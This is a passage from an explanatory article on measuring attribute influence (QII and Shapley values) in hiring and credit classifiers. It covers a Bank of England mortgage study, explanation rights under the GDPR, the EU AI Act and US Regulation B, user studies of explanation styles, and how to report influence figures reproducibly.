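Using the wrong population affects QII in two ways, because the dataset supplies both the people being assessed and the replacement values. Suppose an auditor tests rule 1, which hires everyone who can lift, on equal numbers of women and men who didn't apply to the company. If 30% of these women and 40% of these men can lift, she would calculate the influence of lifting ability on women's hiring as 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, whereas it is −0.20 among the company's own applicants.

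Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run the classifier on its own records and release a synthetic or randomised version of the results, with a differential privacy guarantee. The auditor can then estimate the gap without querying the classifier. To measure influence this way, she would also need the company to run the altered records and report the results honestly. A company may also prepare for a test it knows about, so a good result is weaker evidence if the test was announced.

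### The Bank of England's mortgage study

*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of England working paper on mortgage defaults, is the fullest applied case. Two of its four authors, Anupam Datta and Sen, had helped invent QII. The researchers trained their own model, so the study shows how a bank or regulator might use the method but does not audit a lender.

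The data covered 6 million UK mortgages, according to Jung and Bracke, two of the paper's authors. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019), a preview of the project by staff of the Bank and the FCA, describes the model as gradient boosted trees. The researchers compared it with a simpler linear model and used Shapley values to measure influence.

The age of the mortgage was the most important driver of default risk in both models. Other leading attributes included the current interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). The models relied mostly on the same attributes but differed in how important the interest rate was.

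Bracke and colleagues report that the main drivers are consistent with earlier research in economics and finance. This is reassuring about the model, but it does not show that the measurement is correct. If the model had learned something false about borrowers, a correct measurement would have produced results that conflicted with the earlier research.

The chart of the main drivers uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. The same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in risk. An increase in the risk of default from 1% to 2% is about the same size in log-odds as an increase from 10% to 18%. A lender who wants to know how many more defaults to expect would need the influence on the probability of default instead.

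#### Differences between groups of loans

In the linear model, each extra percentage point on the interest rate changes the predicted log-odds of default by the same amount for everyone. In the tree-based model, the effect depends on the borrower's other attributes. Jung and Bracke plotted the interest rate against its influence for a sample of borrowers. The linear model gave a straight line, while the tree-based model gave a scatter of points with no simple shape.

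Explanations therefore varied significantly between groups of loans, and Bracke and colleagues used clustering, which sorts similar cases together, to find the main kinds of explanation. A single average would have been inadequate, as the hiring example shows. Under rule 2, which hires only men who can lift, the Shapley values of lifting ability average zero over all 100 applicants, but grouping the explanations would reveal four kinds of applicant, with values from −0.35 to +0.40.

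#### Questions the study could and could not answer

Jung and Bracke distinguish five questions that people ask about a model:

1. What drove the decision in one case?
2. What drives the model's decisions in general?
3. How does the model differ from a simpler one?
4. How does the model work?
5. How will it behave in new conditions?

A borrower mostly cares about the first question, while a bank manager or regulator may need answers to the rest. QII answers the first directly. The researchers answered the second by averaging thousands of individual explanations, and the third by comparing the two models' averages. Plots such as the interest rate plot partly answer the fourth.

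The fifth is the hardest. Jung and Bracke give the example of a 10% interest rate, far outside the range they plotted. The linear model would extend its straight line, but the plot doesn't show what the tree-based model would do. The researchers therefore ran simulations on data that had not been used to train or test the model. These simulations show what the model would predict at 10%, but not whether borrowers would behave that way.

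Bracke and colleagues conclude that "notable model uncertainties do remain", and Jung and Bracke say that any explanation of a complex model has to be approximate. Correlated inputs, such as the loan amount and monthly repayment in Cickovic and Serafino's example, make explanation harder.

Anupam Datta and Sen also co-founded TruEra. Its guide *Choosing an Influence Algorithm* describes a proprietary, licensed version of QII offered alongside the free SHAP package. The data company Snowflake acquired TruEra's platform in 2024.

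### What the law requires

#### The EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) interpreted this right in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because her credit standing was insufficient according to Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

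The customer is entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

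A QII report meets part of this standard. It comes from running the actual classifier, and it shows which of a person's attributes counted for or against her. But it averages over random changes, while the court suggested showing the effect of particular changes. Under rule 2, the woman who can lift would need to know that she would have got the job if her entry had been "man". The woman who cannot lift would need to know that she would have needed both "man" and "can lift" to get it.

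If the company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the court requires it to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess job applicants and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right applies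 even when a human makes the final decision.

When a person makes the final decision, QII can help explain only part of it. It can show that an applicant's work history lowered her score, but not how much the score influenced the recruiter who rejected her. Measuring that would require showing the recruiter the same application with a different score, and the recruiter may remember the first version.

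It is unclear when people can start using this right. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left it unchanged. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, which Article 86 relies on. A lender who receives a request in December 2026 could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that is correct.

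Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps using an older classifier without changing its design significantly might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

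#### Refusals of credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

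The commentary allows a lender to choose reasons from a credit score by identifying the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 60. An applicant gets 50 points and is refused.

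| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, those who only just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 30 | −15 | 16 | −1 |
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | −8 | 22 | −12 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 27 | −2 | 23 | +2 |
| **Total** | 50 | 75 | −25 | 61 | −11 |

The main reason is income under the first method and credit history under the second, and the lender may give either. Each difference also equals the factor's QII influence on her score, with replacement values drawn from all applicants under the first method and from those who only just passed under the second. This holds because replacing one factor changes only that factor's points, and the new points average out to the group's average. When a score is a simple sum, the Shapley values are the same.

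Many machine-learning models do not calculate a score by adding up points for each factor, so there are no points to compare with an average. Shapley values are a natural way to extend the commentary's methods to these models, because they agree with those methods whenever the score is a sum. The commentary does not say whether Shapley values are acceptable for other models.

It does require the reasons to relate to factors the system actually scored. This favours drawing replacement values independently of the applicant's other attributes, because drawing them conditionally on those attributes can assign influence to an attribute the model ignores.

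Listing the true reasons for a decision can also expose unlawful ones. In the report on Mr X, the man from the census data, marital status counted against him most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits American lenders from discriminating based on marital status, so such a report could be evidence against a lender.

The federal government has meanwhile moved away from disparate-impact rules, which can make a practice unlawful because of its effect on a group even when nobody intended to discriminate. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to make enforcing these rules a low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed stating in Regulation B that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Under that reading, the bureau would give little weight to evidence that income drives a racial gap, but evidence that the classifier uses race directly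 would still matter. The proposal did not concern the duty to give reasons.

### How people judge the explanations

Reuben Binns and colleagues tested how people react to explanations of this kind in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). They described automated decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotion at work, and explained them in four styles:

- Input influence, based on QII, listed the attributes and how strongly each counted for or against the person.
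- Sensitivity described how an attribute would have to change for the decision to be different.
- Case-based explanations described a similar person from the training data.
- Demographic explanations gave the outcomes of people in the same categories, such as the same age group.

Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and ran two online experiments. In the larger one, 325 people each saw only one explanation style, and the style made no clear difference to how just they thought the decisions were. The type of decision mattered more. In the smaller one, 65 people saw all the styles and judged them differently, with case-based explanations tending to do worse. Someone refused a loan normally receives one explanation and has nothing to compare it with, so the larger experiment is closer to real life. They conclude that there may be no best style.

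Jonathan Dodge and colleagues used the same four styles in *Explaining Models* (2019) but generated the explanations from a working model. They asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Some predictions came from a model trained on the original data, and others from a model trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias.

People again judged case-based explanations less fair. Explanations of the whole model, including input influence, tended to make people more confident in it. Sensitivity explanations were better at exposing individual cases where a different race would have changed the prediction. This fits the mathematics, since a sensitivity explanation states that the prediction would change if the defendant's race were different, while readers have to infer the problem from a list of influences.

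Both studies measured perceived fairness, which can be a poor guide to how fairly a classifier treats people. A company could choose the explanation that makes its customers least suspicious, even if another would reveal more.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Navita Goyal and colleagues found that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used a protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. Explanations also made people more likely to go along with the model's biases. Telling people about the bias and the proxy's correlation with the protected attribute helped them recognise indirect bias and make fairer decisions. This suggests that a QII report should say which attributes are proxies, because readers may not work that out from a list of influences.

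Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). In their study, people predicted someone's occupation from a short biography with help from a model. Highlighting the words that influenced the model did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes. People overruled recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, but they relied on the model more when the words seemed relevant to the job, including when it made stereotyped mistakes.

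### Obtaining a different decision

A refused applicant often wants to know what to change before applying again. The FCA article lists this among the main questions a borrower would ask, and Jung and Bracke suggest that explaining an individual decision could help to answer it. A list of influences is not enough to answer it, because the list compares the applicant with other people and does not identify changes that would alter the decision.

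The applicant with 50 points needs ten more. Suppose the lender gives 35 points to anyone without debts. She has 25 points for debts, so paying them off would bring her total to exactly 60 and get her the loan. Yet the lender would not have named debts as the main reason for refusing her under either method. Debts had the least negative influence when it compared her with all applicants, and counted in her favour when it compared her with those who only just passed. Raising her credit history to the average for all applicants would add only eight points, and the lender would refuse her again.

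The lender has to search for a useful change, for example by trying different values in her record, alone and in combination, and running the classifier each time. It also has to know which changes she can make. She may be able to repay a debt, but she cannot become younger, and a longer credit history takes years.

Changing one attribute is also harder in life than in a record, because others may change with it. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her income rises, but she has spent less time with her current employer, which may reduce her chance of approval. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) point out that a recommended change in an attribute may not correspond to a clear action, and that the model may have changed by the time the person reapplies. A lender that recommends changes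 should therefore say how long it will honour its advice.

Cickovic and Serafino recommend examining how a model's outputs respond to structured "what if" changes, instead of relying mainly on attribution to understand the model. For an individual applicant, one can use influence to identify what set her apart from other applicants, then search through "what if" changes to find what would have changed the result.

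### What a report must state

Suppose the moving company reports that gender had an influence of −0.20 on women's hiring under rule 2. This could be the Shapley value, with replacement values drawn from all applicants. It could also be the influence found by replacing only gender, with values drawn only from the men, since every woman would then be recorded as a man and the company would hire the 20% who can lift. An auditor who replaced only gender, but with values from all applicants, would get −0.10 and might wrongly accuse the company of an error.

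Such differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions. To reproduce a QII figure, another analyst needs six pieces of information.

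| Item | What to state | Example for gender under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | The statistic, the group, how the analyst assigned people to it, and the meaning of the sign | Share of women hired on the real records minus the share after replacement, with gender taken from the original applications |
| Replacement distribution | Where the new values came from, and whether values replaced together came from one person | All 100 applicants, with both values from the same person |
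| Sets | Which attributes or columns the analyst replaced, separately and together | Gender, lifting ability, and both together |
| Averaging rule | Whether the figure is a single, joint or marginal influence, a Shapley value or another index | Shapley value, averaged over both orders |
| Data | The number and dates of the records, any exclusions, the size of each group and the version of the classifier | All 50 women and 50 men who applied, and the rule used to judge them |
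| Error | The number of draws, the margin of error and the population it applies to, and any noise added for privacy | No sampling error for these applicants, because the analyst calculated every combination; a wider population would need its own margin |

With these details and access to the classifier, an auditor can repeat the whole calculation. The company should keep the exact version of the classifier, the records used in the calculation, and the order of any random shuffles, so that the auditor can reproduce the same figures and not just similar ones.

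A reader without access to the classifier can check that the Shapley values for gender and lifting ability add up to their joint influence on women's hiring, −0.30. If the values did not, the reader would know the report was wrong or incomplete.
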